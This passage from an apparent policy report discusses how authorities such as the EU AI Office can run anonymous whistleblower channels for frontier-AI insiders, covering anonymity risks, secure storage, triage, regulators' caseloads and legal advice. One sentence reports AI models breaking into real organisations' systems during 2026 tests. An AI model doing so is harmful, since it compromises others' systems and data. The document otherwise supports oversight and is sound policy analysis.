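The Directive's chapter on outside channels, *External Reporting and Follow-up*, lists what an authority must publish, including the conditions for legal protection, its contact details, whether it records phone calls, how it will ask for more information, how it keeps reports confidential, and where to get confidential advice. The authority must also explain when a reporter is safe from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement. At launch, the AI Office warned in its FAQ that the law did not yet protect people from retaliation for breaching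 such agreements. The law now provides that protection.

The page needs a warning about work devices near the top, although the Directive does not require one. Encryption hides what a visitor types, but whoever runs the network can usually see which sites she visits. The address of the AI Office's mailbox, as Latvijas Banka gives it, contains the word "whistleblower", so a single line in a company's network log could prompt the company to look for the visitor. A neutral address would reduce this risk at almost no cost, but the visitor should still use her own device and a connection that her employer does not control.

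A report's language can also help identify the reporter. The tool accepts any official EU language, and Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025) says the tool includes translation. This helps people who explain themselves best in their first language. But if a company has only two Estonian employees and the AI Office receives a report about it in Estonian, anyone who sees the original can guess who wrote it. The company's working language, usually English, is safer.

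### Ways to make first contact

Every method of contact reveals something about the reporter, even if the message contains no name. The table compares five methods. Its last column ranks them roughly by price, because the exact price depends on how many languages and hours the authority has to cover.

| Method | What it can expose | How the authority can reply | Cost to the authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
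| Ordinary e-mail | Sender's address, subject line and time, in logs at both ends; often the message itself | By e-mail | Almost nothing |
| Web form | Visitor's internet address, if the server records it; any details the form demands | Only if she leaves an address | Low: building and securing a page |
| Encrypted two-way platform | The visit to the site; the messages, if someone obtains a password or key | Through the inbox, without a name | Higher: hosting or a licence, security tests, trained staff |
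| Phone line | Number, call records and voice | Only if she rings back or leaves a number | High if staff answer; lower for voicemail |
| Lawyer | The lawyer's name | Through the lawyer | Low: the client or a charity pays |

An encrypted platform is the best main channel for reports about frontier AI, because it lets investigators ask the reporter the technical questions they will nearly always have after reading the first message. E-mail allows questions too, but it leaves traces on servers that neither the reporter nor the authority controls. An insider can open an e-mail account under a false name, but her anonymity then depends on her making no mistakes. Free software such as GlobaLeaks saves an authority the licence fee for a platform, but someone still has to maintain the software and answer the messages.

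A phone line suits people who want to ask a question before putting anything in writing. The Directive requires national authorities to accept oral reports, by telephone or voice message, and to arrange a meeting if the reporter asks for one. In describing its own tool, the Commission mentions only a written inbox.

The Directive's rules on phone calls don't work well for anonymous callers. Its chapter *Provisions Applicable to Internal and External Reporting* allows an authority to record a call only with the caller's consent, and requires it to let her check, correct and sign the transcript. This protects her from being misquoted, but she can't sign her name and stay anonymous. The authority could instead put the transcript in an online inbox and let her approve it there.

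A lawyer can remove identifying details from the report, submit it and relay questions without telling the authority who the client is. In some places, a court can order a lawyer to name a client despite legal privilege, so the client should ask about this at the first meeting. Accepting reports from lawyers costs an authority almost nothing and adds protection, but the authority can't rely on this route alone, since many insiders don't have a lawyer.

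Some authorities accept nearly every form of contact. Luxembourg's Office for Whistleblowers, which helps people find the right authority but does not investigate, accepts an online form, phone calls, e-mail, post and appointments. It prefers the form, according to OSIG's *What happens when you contact us*. A report is more likely to reach the wrong person when there are several routes. The Directive therefore requires staff who receive a report by accident to keep the reporter's identity secret and to forward it promptly and unchanged to the people responsible.

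### The complaints tool is not anonymous

An insider who chooses the AI Office's complaints tool by mistake has to give her name. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the office's three channels: the whistleblower tool, the complaints tool, which is open to any person or organisation, and a channel for "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model.

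The European Commission says the complaints tool is "not an anonymous reporting channel." A complainant must give identification and contact details, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the suspected violation. She gets a reference number to quote in later correspondence. The AI Office promises to treat the complaint confidentially and to refer it to another authority only with her prior consent.

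The engineer would gain nothing by giving the office her name through the complaints tool. The tool excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers under Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, including the duty to evaluate the riskiest models.

The Commission can reasonably ask for names in the other two channels. A consumer who complains about an AI system seldom risks her job, and the office may need to ask her what happened. Downstream providers send a signed form by ordinary e-mail, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. That is adequate for a company with a commercial dispute and its own lawyers. The Commission directs eligible insiders from both pages to the anonymous tool. It could also ask "Do you work with the company?" before asking for a name.

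### The inbox and the documents

The first message does not have to contain secrets. AIWI says the AI Office will advise people on the process and on whether the channel is right for them. The engineer can begin by asking whether the office handles reports about missing safety tests, and decide how much more to say once she has an answer.

The reporter has to log back in to read the reply. Many anonymous platforms generate a random code when she submits a report, and she uses it to open an inbox that isn't linked to an e-mail address. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, a German university, lets reporters choose a username and password instead, according to the privacy notice for its portal (KIT). A username they choose themselves is easier to remember, but a random code is safer because they may choose a name they use elsewhere.

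The return code has to be long, because anyone who guesses it can read the conversation. An attacker who can try a thousand codes a second would find a particular six-digit code in about eight minutes on average, but a sixteen-digit code would take him over 150,000 years. The server should also block repeated attempts. A complainant can quote her reference number in an e-mail because it only labels a case, but staff who use both systems need to know that a return code works like a password.

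The authority cannot send a reminder to a reporter if it doesn't have her address, and it cannot restore a lost code unless it has some other way to recognise her. The page should tell her when to look for a reply, and to write the code down and keep it away from work. If her employer later punishes her for the report, the code may also help her prove that she made it.

The AI Office's tool accepts supporting documents, which can reveal more about the reporter's identity than the message does. A file may contain its author's name, comments or a record of changes. Some companies give each recipient a slightly different copy so that they can trace a leaked one to the person who received it. The authority can strip hidden data from a file before anyone else sees it, but it can't erase any record the company has of who downloaded the file.

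The insider should therefore hold back the document at first and tell the authority what it is called and where the company keeps it. An authority that can demand documents, such as the AI Office, may then obtain a copy from the company. This is slower, and the company might destroy the document first. If she thinks that likely, she should ask a lawyer whether she may lawfully keep a copy.

### Storage, access and referral

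How well encryption protects a report depends on where it is applied and who holds the keys. The European Commission says in *Securing the Digital Space* that its sister tool for reports about online platforms encrypts data "both in transit and at rest". Encryption in transit stops an eavesdropper from reading a report on its way to the server. Encryption at rest stops anyone without the key from reading a stolen disk. Neither helps if an intruder gets into a server that holds the key. To protect against that, the report has to be encrypted so that only the staff who handle it can read it, with keys that the company hosting the server never has.

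The Directive requires national authorities to prevent their own unauthorised staff, as well as outsiders, from seeing reports. Only trained, designated staff may handle them. A good system also logs who opens each report, and someone outside the team checks the log. Otherwise a curious colleague could look up a case unnoticed.

Authorities have to store reports securely so they can be used in later investigations, but for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. They must delete personal data that is clearly irrelevant. The Directive sets no fixed period, so an authority should choose one, publish it, and delete reports that led nowhere when it ends.

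If an authority receives a report that belongs with another authority, the Directive requires it to forward the report securely within a reasonable time and to tell the reporter without delay. It also may not reveal her identity to anyone except the staff authorised to receive or follow up on reports, unless she explicitly consents. The safest way to obey both rules is to ask her through the inbox before sending anything that could identify her, and to send a version without the identifying details if she refuses. The first authority should keep the inbox open afterwards and relay questions, so she doesn't have to start again with strangers.

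A reporter may not know which protection she will get until someone has classified her report. The European Central Bank sorts reports into three groups, according to the privacy statement for its whistleblowing platform (ECB). Reports of breaches of the relevant EU law by banks or their supervisors fall under a special protection regime, and the ECB must forward them to a national authority if they are relevant to it. Reports about the ECB's other tasks go to the department concerned. The ECB does not forward irrelevant reports, and deletes the personal data in them once the retention period ends. A reporter who misjudges the category could find that her report has gone to an ordinary department. An AI mailbox should give every report the same protection until the reporter has heard how the authority classified it.

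### What the AI Office promises

The AI Office makes several promises about its mailbox, and most of them concern things that only the office can see. AIWI's account of the FAQ and the confidentiality policy contains the most detail:

- Three dedicated staff members receive all reports.
- The office needs the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.
- Reports arrive on an ISO-certified platform that allows anonymous communication in both directions.
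- The office will train its staff in handling reports.

The Commission adds that it has documented internal procedures to protect identities. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, mentions certified encryption and restricted internal access. These accounts agree, but they all repeat the Commission's own claims. AIWI, which knows the channel better than most outsiders, writes that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

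The certificate is limited evidence that the mailbox protects a reporter's identity. AIWI does not say which ISO standard the platform meets. Certification to ISO 27001, the best-known standard for information security, shows that an organisation manages its security risks systematically, but a certified company can still record visitors' internet addresses. The mailbox is also on a web domain that belongs to Integrity Line, a commercial whistleblowing platform, rather than on the Commission's own. An outside supplier therefore probably runs at least part of the system, and an insider would want to know whether the supplier's staff can read reports.

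Independent experts could settle much of this. The AI Office could hire a firm to attack the mailbox, then publish a summary of the results, including which faults it fixed. An auditor could send test reports and check who opened them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, could inspect the records.

Even an honest and well-run office cannot promise complete confidentiality. Under the Directive, an authority may disclose a reporter's identity if the law requires it for an investigation or a court case, for example to protect the rights of the accused. The authority must first warn her and explain why in writing, unless the warning would jeopardise the proceedings. A court cannot make an authority hand over a name it never had, so an insider who fears a lawsuit has a good reason to stay anonymous even if she trusts the staff.

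### How the content identifies the reporter

Even a perfect mailbox can't protect an insider's identity if her report contains something only she could have known. Suppose that 40 people at the engineer's company know that nobody ran a required biosecurity test. She drafts three versions of her report, and each adds one detail. The numbers are invented.

| What the report says | People who could have written it | Chance that a random guess is right |
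| --- | --- | --- |
| The company released the model without the biosecurity test | 40 | 2.5% |
| Managers decided this at the release meeting on 3 March | 8 | 12.5% |
| A table circulated the week before marked the test "not started" | 2 | 50% |

The last detail can expose the reporter, even though it looks harmless by itself. Perhaps fifteen people received the table, more than attended the meeting, but only two did both. The company finds them by comparing the lists of recipients and attendees. If one of them argued against the release at the meeting, the company may not need to guess which of the two is the reporter.

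An insider can estimate these numbers before she writes by asking who else knew each detail, and then who knew all of them. She should keep the details that the authority needs in order to act and leave out those that only make the story more convincing. The AI Office needs to know which model and test are involved so that it can demand the company's records. If the records are incomplete, it can ask about the meeting later through the inbox.

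Investigators' questions can expose the reporter even if the company never sees the report. If the AI Office asks for the minutes of 3 March, the company will know that the source was one of eight people. If the Office asks for the minutes of every release meeting that year, along with all the biosecurity results, it gets the same document and reveals much less. It could also send the same request to several companies. Broad requests are often the only way to hide where a question came from, but they take everyone more time, and a company may object that they are disproportionate.

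The Directive's duty of confidentiality covers any information from which someone could "directly or indirectly" deduce the reporter's identity, so blacking out the name is not enough. Before an authority shares a passage with anyone outside the authorised staff, it should ask the reporter which details could point to her, because she knows who was present at the events she describes.

Most insiders raise a problem with their employer first, and New York's law normally requires them to. The company then has a suspect before the authority asks any questions, and no mailbox can prevent that. An insider who has already raised the problem internally should assume that her employer will identify her, and should get legal advice before she reports to the authority.

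Even statistics can identify a reporter. Ganz and Koch want authorities to publish anonymised figures on the cases they receive, their outcomes and how long they took. Insiders need such figures to judge whether reporting is worth the risk. But if an authority receives only a handful of reports and announces that one of them, in March, concerned a particular company, that company will know to look for the reporter. The authority should publish annual totals for all companies together, and give no further detail until the investigations are over.

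### The mailbox as a target

A successful mailbox collects the names of people who have reported their employers, along with those employers' secrets. It may also collect technical details that are dangerous in themselves, such as the prompts that made a model give useful advice on building a pathogen. Rival companies, criminals and foreign intelligence services would have reasons to break in, and an employer looking for a source might too. Some attackers may be AI models. According to Help Net Security, an OpenAI model and three Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests in 2026.

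The mailbox adds one more copy of trade secrets that the company already stores, usually on systems that far more people can reach. Closing it would not stop the reports either, since some insiders would send them by ordinary e-mail or give them to a journalist. The risk to trade secrets is therefore a weaker reason for an authority not to run such a mailbox than some people think. The risk to identities is more serious, because the mailbox would hold a list of whistleblowers from many companies, which no single company has, and one theft could expose them all.

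The best safeguard is to collect less. The upload page should tell people not to send model weights, working attack code, or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. An insider can report that a model gave dangerous advice in nine of ten attempts without attaching the answers. If investigators need to see the answers, they can arrange a safer way to receive them or inspect them on the company's premises. If the authority never asks for names, a thief would find fewer of them, but could still identify people from what they wrote, as the example of the 40 colleagues shows.

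Staff should move reports off the public server quickly, for example to a computer with no internet connection, and delete the inbox copies once the reporter no longer needs them. They should store contact details separately from technical material, encrypted with different keys, so that specialists can read test results without seeing the reporter's name. Files from strangers may contain malware, so staff should open them on an isolated machine.

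These precautions make the work slower. A specialist who can't take a file to her own desk will need more time to assess it, and a tiny team with exclusive access can stall when two members are ill. In *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, its response to the launch, the campaign group Blueprint for Free Speech asks for channels that are anonymous but also staffed well enough to understand the technical issues. An authority can do both if it grants access case by case, so that the intake team reads everything and a specialist sees only the part she has to judge.

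The Directive bars an authority from using or disclosing trade secrets beyond what proper follow-up requires. This should reassure companies that officials will not use a report about a missing test to study their research. The rule does not prevent theft, so the authority also needs a plan for a break-in. It should decide beforehand how to warn reporters who can be reached only through the inbox that the intruder may have read. It could post a notice on its public page, but this would work only if it had told reporters from the start to look there.

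## Triaging reports, investigating and reporting back

A report that arrives safely in the mailbox still has to reach someone who can judge it and act on it. Triage means sorting incoming reports by remit, credibility, severity and urgency. An authority that does it badly may overlook a true warning or give away who sent it. The handling of a report has eight steps:

1. Acknowledge the report.
2. Check that it falls within the authority's remit, and redirect it if it doesn't.
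3. Assess how credible the account is and how serious the danger would be.
4. Escalate it at once if someone could soon be hurt.
5. Ask the reporter follow-up questions.
6. Investigate without showing the company that a report exists.
7. Tell the reporter what the authority has done or plans to do, and why.
8. Close the case and record the reasons.

Officers can't always follow this order. They should look for imminent danger the first time they read a report, even before they acknowledge it.

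### Deadlines

The Whistleblower Directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report. They may skip the acknowledgement if the reporter asks them to, or if they have reason to think it would risk revealing her identity. They have three months, or six in justified cases, to give her feedback, which means telling her what they have done or plan to do about the report and why. The investigation can run well past that deadline, and they tell her the final outcome when it ends.

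These deadlines do not bind the AI Office or any authority in Britain or the United States. Ganz and Koch want American law to set similar deadlines. The British government's guidance for prescribed persons, *Whistleblowing* (2026), sets a deadline for publishing annual statistics but none for replying to a whistleblower.

An authority could meet the Directive's three-month deadline and still reply after the company had released the model. Nathan Labenz's whole dispute with OpenAI lasted only about three months. For models that are not yet public, the authority should set itself shorter targets, such as reading every report within one working day and sending its first questions within a week.

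### Remit, credibility and severity

The British guidance states that only an employment tribunal can decide whether a complaint legally counts as whistleblowing, and that authorities should take any concern about wrongdoing seriously. A complaint's legal status affects the reporter's protection but has no bearing on whether her information is true. According to the annual whistleblowing report of the Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers, *Prescribed Persons (Reports on Disclosures of Information) Regulations 2017* (2026), the Bank assessed 271 disclosures in the year to March 2026 and sent all of them to its supervisors, including 14 that it decided were not legally protected. Seven of those 14 came from people who did not meet the definition of a whistleblower or did not see themselves as one.

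A report's credibility depends mostly on how the reporter knows what she claims. She may have seen a test result herself, heard about it from a colleague, or guessed it from a cancelled meeting. An officer should record which, and compare her account with public documents such as the company's safety framework.

To assess severity, the officer can use the questions from the *Chambers* case about the likelihood, timing and seriousness of the harm. It is best to score severity separately from credibility, because a combined score could rank a thinly supported claim of catastrophe level with a well-documented claim about a late form, even though only the first needs a quick check that day.

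Suppose an insider writes on Friday evening that her company will release a model on Monday with its biosecurity safeguards switched off. The authority should already have decided which officer may call the company, whom to ask for, and who can approve an emergency order. The officer can ask which safeguards will be active at release without mentioning a report, but such a specific question on a Saturday will make the company suspect that someone reported it. If there is time, the officer should warn the insider before calling. A small team cannot monitor a mailbox at all hours, so its public page should state when staff read messages and whom to contact in an emergency.

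### The technical knowledge that AI reports demand

Ganz and Koch argue that any agency receiving reports about AI needs enough technical expertise to evaluate them, either on its staff or within easy reach. Suppose a report says that a model "scored 61% on the virology test, and our limit is 50%". To judge how serious this is, an officer has to find out:

- which version of the model the company tested, since developers test many versions before a release
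- whether the safeguards were on, since a company may switch them off to measure what the model can do without them
- how hard the testers tried to get a high score, for instance by giving the model software tools or several attempts
- whether the scoring was sound, and how well human experts do on the same test.

Depending on the answers, the company may have released a dangerous model, or it may have found a problem in an early version and fixed it.

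The intake team needs at least one person who knows to ask these questions. Outside experts can help interpret the answers, but many have worked for a leading developer, own shares in one or need its permission to test models. The field is so small that an expert might also recognise the reporter from the details. The authority should check for conflicts of interest before it shows an expert even the technical passage.

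### Turning a vague claim into a request for documents

First messages are often too vague to check. For example, an authority might receive the message "They buried a bad test result so they could ship the new model." The officer would then reply through the inbox with five questions.

| Officer's question | Reporter's answer | Records that could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which model and which test? | The model released in May; a test of whether it helps people make pathogens | All pathogen test results for that model |
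| How do you know? | I saw the score on an internal results page in April | The page and its edit history |
| What was bad about it? | It was above the limit in our safety framework | The framework in force in April |
| What happened next? | The team ran the test again with different settings and got a lower score | Dates, settings and scores of every run |
| What did the company publish? | Only the second score | Drafts of the published report, with comments |

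The claim is now that the company ran the test twice, got a first score above its own limit, and published only the second score. The company's records can show whether this is true, and they may also show an innocent reason for it. If a programming error inflated the first score, the team was right to repeat the test and should be able to point to the error.

To avoid pointing to the source, the authority should ask the company for more than the last column of the table. It could request the results of all dangerous-capability tests on every model released that year, including repeated and discarded runs, which would cover the April result without singling it out. The request could also include the settings, the dates and the reasons for leaving any run out.

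The officer should not ask the reporter to fetch the documents herself, because she might break the law or leave a trace in her employer's logs.

### Investigating without revealing the report

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sometimes follows up a report using what it calls "indirect" strategies. The FCA's *Whistleblowing qualitative assessment survey 2022* (2023) explains that the regulator has to get information from a firm without revealing who the whistleblower is, or even that there is one. This is hardest when the whistleblower still works in the part of the firm being examined.

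Two of the Bank of England's anonymised cases suggest how a regulator can follow up a whistleblower's report without revealing it, by making inquiries that supervisors might have made without a tip. After a whistleblower reported that a firm was poorly prepared for disruptions, the Bank reviewed the firm's overall approach to preparing for them. After another alleged that a firm had inflated its profits on new business, the Bank spoke to the firm and its external auditors about how it reported those profits.

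An AI authority makes fewer routine inquiries than the FCA, so it is harder to disguise one prompted by a whistleblower's report. The FCA regulates nearly 35,000 businesses, so a request for information from it is unremarkable. Only a few companies build frontier models, and if an authority seldom asks them for anything, each request will start a search for the whistleblower. The authority could avoid this by asking every developer for its test records each quarter. Officers could then check some reports against documents they already had, and a request prompted by a report would look like any other.

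Indirect methods are slow. Cases that the FCA's supervisors closed in the year to March 2022 took 12.25 months on average, partly because the FCA keeps a case open until the firm has made any required changes. An authority could tell the reporter its conclusion as soon as it reached one, and keep the case open while it checked on the company.

### Caseloads and results

Financial regulators publish enough figures to give a new authority some idea of what to expect. The table uses the FCA's *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) and the Bank of England's report, both for the year to March 2026. The SEC's figures, for the year to September 2026, come from National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

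| Regulator | Reports received | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FCA | 1,375 | Of 1,252 cases closed: significant action in 59 (5%), action to reduce harm in 464 (37%), informed its work in 662 (53%), recorded only in 43 (3%), other in 24 (2%) |
| Bank of England | 271, of which 257 protected | Of the 257: 17 helped supervisors manage a possible risk, 94 kept for future reference, 57 of low value, 89 still under assessment |
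| SEC | About 26,000 | Awards to 65 people |

The FCA says 42% of the cases it closed led to direct action. Most of these fell under "action to reduce harm", which includes visiting a firm or asking it for information. Only 5% led to stronger measures, such as enforcement, a review by an outside expert or restrictions on what the firm may do. Of the 168 protected disclosures the Bank had finished assessing, 17 (10%) had helped supervisors manage a risk. The two regulators' totals overlap, because 176 of the Bank's 257 protected disclosures came from the FCA.

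A report can be true and useful without leading to enforcement, so 5% is not the chance that a regulator will believe a whistleblower. But most reports, even to experienced regulators, lead to no result that the whistleblower can see. An AI authority should explain this on its public page so that whistleblowers who hear nothing don't assume it is indifferent.

The SEC's awards are an even poorer measure of how many tips were good. The agency pays an award only after a case has succeeded and brought penalties of more than $1 million, so the people it paid in 2026 had generally sent their tips in earlier years. The same is true of the 47 people it paid in fiscal 2024, when it received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals.

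A few people can also distort the number of tips. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) attributes about 12,000 of that year's 27,000 tips to two individuals, who had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Without those two, the SEC received about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Tips from everyone else rose to about 15,000 in 2025.

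A regulator that receives more tips does not necessarily bring more cases. Tips to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rose from 18,000 in fiscal 2023 to 26,000 in 2026, while its enforcement actions fell from 784 to 348, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The SEC's leadership says it has chosen to bring fewer and better cases.

### How many reports a small team can handle

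Critics say the SEC's whistleblower programme has far too few staff to sift its tips. Beri and Baker (2026) repeat the criticism in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* and put the team at 30 to 50 people. If the team had shared the 24,980 submissions of 2024 equally, each person would have had about 500 to 830, which would allow between two and three and a half hours per submission in a working year of 1,700 hours.

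This overstates the problem, because the staff could presumably deal quickly with most of the 14,000 tips that came from two people. The other 11,000 come to about 220 to 370 per staff member. But the office also has to process award claims, which leaves less time for tips.

An AI authority would receive far fewer reports, but each could take much longer. The following estimate for a team of three, like the AI Office's, is only illustrative, and all its other numbers are assumptions. Each officer spends 1,200 hours a year on cases, after leave, training and administration, which gives the team 3,600 hours. Out of every 100 reports:

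- 80 take 5 hours each to read, answer and then close or refer (400 hours)
- 15 take 40 hours each, because they need follow-up questions and an expert opinion (600 hours)
- 5 take 300 hours each, because they lead to an investigation (1,500 hours).

A hundred reports therefore take 2,500 hours, and the team can handle 144 a year. If 10 in every 100 led to an investigation and only 75 were quick to handle, the team could handle about 90 a year. The number of serious reports matters much more than the total, because two extra investigations take more time than a hundred irrelevant messages.

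If Koch is right that only dozens of insiders will ever consider raising an alarm, three officers might be enough in an ordinary year. But a scandal could bring several serious reports in the same month, so the authority should train and vet a few staff from other teams beforehand to help when this happens.

### What whistleblowers said about the FCA

In January 2022 the FCA asked 68 people who had recently reported to it about their experience, and 21 completed the survey. Fifteen were dissatisfied with how the FCA had handled their report, four were neutral and two were satisfied, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Thirteen had gone to the FCA after their employer ignored an internal complaint.

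Respondents complained most about feedback. According to the FCA, they said its updates "lacked substance" and did not reveal whether it was investigating. Eight of the nine who had heard the final outcome were dissatisfied with it. Respondents were happier about confidentiality, and 13 of the 21 said the FCA had explained very or extremely well how it would protect their identity. About half said they would report to the FCA again.

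The FCA also concluded that respondents understood how their reports would progress, but in its own table, nine of the 19 people who answered that question said the FCA had not explained this well.

The survey shows that many of these whistleblowers could not tell whether the FCA had investigated. It can't establish that the FCA investigated badly, because the sample is small and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Someone who hoped for a prosecution may also be unhappy with a good investigation that ended without one.

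Whistleblowers had reason to complain of delay. In April 2022 the FCA was still assessing 801 of the 1,041 reports it had received in the previous twelve months. Akin Gump's *The FCA Pledges to Improve Its Whistleblowing Framework* cites figures from a freedom of information request in May 2022, when the FCA was still assessing 149 of its 1,179 reports from 2019 and 304 of its 1,075 from 2020.

The FCA cannot tell whistleblowers everything, because section 348 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 requires it to keep information it gets from firms confidential. After the survey, it decided it could still tell them more than it had been. It promised to explain what steps it had taken, or why it had taken none, and to tell people earlier if it couldn't pursue their report. It also promised a better web form, better staff training and a survey of every whistleblower whose case it closed.

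From September 2023 to March 2024 the FCA tried out fuller closing letters, based on supervisors' notes of how they had assessed and resolved each case. It asked the recipients for their views but, in its reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on whistle-blowers* (2024), refused to release the answers, saying that publishing them could harm its work as a regulator. It also confirmed that it had run no other general survey of whistleblowers since 2022.

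The FCA now sends whistleblowers a letter when it closes a case. It has also reorganised the team, introduced a new case management system and worked through a backlog of old cases. Its 2025/26 report has no new survey results, so outsiders can't tell whether whistleblowers are more satisfied. The FCA takes it as a sign of trust that 68% of whistleblowers left their contact details, but about two thirds also did so around the time of the 2022 survey, when most respondents were dissatisfied.

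Good feedback can also improve the investigation. If, before closing a case, an AI authority tells the reporter that it has examined the company's April pathogen tests, she may notice that the company supplied records of a different test. The authority should give her a few weeks to reply before finalising its decision.

### False and malicious reports

An open reporting channel will receive some reports that are wrong. Many will be honest mistakes, but a disgruntled employee or a rival company could also send a deliberate lie. None of the three regulators says how many of its reports were deliberately false. The FCA found no sign of harm in 3% of the cases it closed, and the Bank described 57 disclosures as low value, but an honest report can fall into either category.

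Beri and Baker reply that existing offices already sift through tens of thousands of unhelpful tips a year. They argue that the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to fines. If that happened often, companies would expect a fine however they behaved and would have less reason to obey the law. An authority can largely prevent this by independently checking any evidence it uses to penalise a company.

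That argument leaves out the burden of checking. A false report takes up officers' time and the company's, and it can be painful for the people it accuses. False reports are also becoming easier to produce, since a language model can write a fluent and technically plausible one in seconds. In November 2026, whistleblower lawyers said that AI was leading to a surge of tips, though they thought some might eventually become "compelling" cases (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*). Officers can no longer treat technical detail as a sign that the writer works in the industry. They could ask an anonymous reporter for a checkable detail that only an insider would know, such as how the company names its internal test reports.

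A reporter who obviously resents the company can still be telling the truth, so resentment alone is not a reason to dismiss a report. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least a third appeared to have a grudge and at least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, so at least a fifth appeared to have both. The sample consists of people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show how often resentful people report falsehoods.

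The Directive requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information, but people who make an honest mistake on reasonable grounds keep their protection. The public page should state both rules, because mentioning only the penalties would deter people who are unsure whether they are right.

Penalties are less effective against people who send too many reports. The SEC can permanently bar someone from its programme for making three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. But that rule covers claims for money, and most of the flood of reports came from two people sending tips. The Directive has a more useful rule, under which member states may let an authority close a repetitive report that contains no significant new information, as long as it tells the reporter why.

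### Publishing annual figures

Most prescribed persons in Britain must publish an annual report on the disclosures they receive, within six months of the end of March. Under the rules set out in *Whistleblowing*, the report gives how many disclosures fell within the authority's remit, how many it decided to take further action on, and a summary of what it did. "Further action" can mean anything from referring a report to another body to taking enforcement action, so two authorities that report the same number may have done very different amounts of work.

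Figures from the same regulator can also be misleading when compared across years. Of the 1,041 reports that the FCA received in 2021/22, only three had led to significant action by April 2022, when most were still open. The 59 cases in its latest report are instead drawn from all cases closed that year, whenever they arrived. Among closed cases, the share that led to some direct action was about 40% in 2021/22 and 42% in 2025/26.

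An AI authority should publish results by the year the reports arrived and update them as cases close. It should list inquiries, changes made by companies and penalties separately. It should also publish how long reporters waited for a first reply and for a conclusion, and how old its open cases are. If it leaves out the age of open cases, it can look efficient by closing easy cases quickly while difficult ones go unanswered for years.

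The Bank of England also publishes short anonymised case histories, which are more informative to potential whistleblowers than percentages. The Bank can keep a firm anonymous because it supervises about 1,300 of them, but readers could easily guess which frontier AI company a case history was about. An AI authority could instead write a realistic example, labelled as fictional, to show how it handles a report.

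## Independent advice before and during a report

Even a good authority can't undo the damage if an insider has already copied the wrong file, told the wrong person or signed an exit agreement. She usually makes those decisions alone, before the authority hears from her. An independent adviser, who answers neither to her employer nor to the authority, can help her make them. The engineer whose company skipped a safety test would bring five questions:

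- Is the concern well founded? The company may have replaced the test with a better one.
- Can she report it? Breaking a published framework violates the law in California, but elsewhere she may have to show a danger.
- Who should receive the report, and whom should she tell first?
- What evidence may she lawfully keep?
- What protection does she have, and how could she lose it?

The first question needs someone who understands AI testing, and the other four need a lawyer. Few people can answer all five, so a good service has to bring both kinds of adviser together safely.

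### Why advice has to come first

Most insiders look for support far too late, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). Insiders are known to have had legal help in only three of the six named cases in AIWI's collection, though some of the others may have had it without saying so.

Suppose the engineer acts without independent advice. Between Monday and Thursday, she texts a friend at another company about the missing test, emails her manager that she is "uncomfortable with the release", forwards the table of test results to her private address, and then talks to a reporter. The company suspends her on Friday, and only then does she call a lawyer.

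By then the lawyer can fix very little. The company can demand the text message in a lawsuit. Her e-mail mentions neither a danger nor a broken rule, so the company can argue that she never made a legally protected report. Going to the reporter may also have hurt her. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, a contact page for a whistleblower lawyer, warns that in some American cases people lose legal protection by going to journalists first.

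The same page advises people not to take confidential information from work before they have talked to a lawyer. Taking it can limit what they recover in a lawsuit. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age discrimination case, an employee had copied confidential papers to protect herself, and her employer found out only during the lawsuit. The US Supreme Court let her claim continue, but held that if the employer would have fired her for the copying alone, she generally couldn't get her job back or receive back pay for the time after the employer found out.

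A journalist who keeps a source's name secret can still expose her. In National Law Review's *Protecting Whistleblowers Takes More Than Keeping a Name Out of a Story*, the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn gives the example of Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor who leaked a classified document to The Intercept. According to Kohn, the outlet agreed not to publish her name but gave the government a copy of the document with information that could be traced to her.

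Early advice has drawbacks too. A lawyer's duty is to the client, and saying nothing is often safest for the client, even when the public would benefit from knowing. A good adviser explains the risks of each option, including silence, and lets the client choose. Advice also takes time. If a dangerous release is due on Monday, an engineer has time to call a lawyer but not to wait three weeks for an expert opinion.

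### What legal privilege covers

Legal privilege protects what the engineer tells her lawyer to get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. In a lawsuit, the company can ask the engineer whether she saw the table, but not what she told her lawyer about it. An existing document doesn't become privileged when she sends it to a lawyer. She can lose the privilege by repeating the advice to a friend. The privilege also doesn't cover a request for help in committing a crime.

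A whistleblower needs her own lawyer because the company's lawyers represent the company. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the company's privilege can cover what employees tell those lawyers. The company can then disclose the conversation even if the employee objects. An employee who reports a danger to the legal department has therefore not received independent advice, even if she feels she has consulted a lawyer.

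Technical advice is generally not privileged if an engineer asks a researcher for it directly. American courts may treat it as privileged if her lawyer brings in the researcher to help the lawyer understand what she has said. That rule comes from *United States v. Kovel* (1961), in which a federal appeals court compared an accountant in a lawyer's office to an interpreter. The court added that the privilege doesn't apply if the client wants the accountant's advice rather than the lawyer's. English law is stricter and generally protects communications with an outside expert only if they are made mainly for a lawsuit that has begun or is reasonably in prospect.

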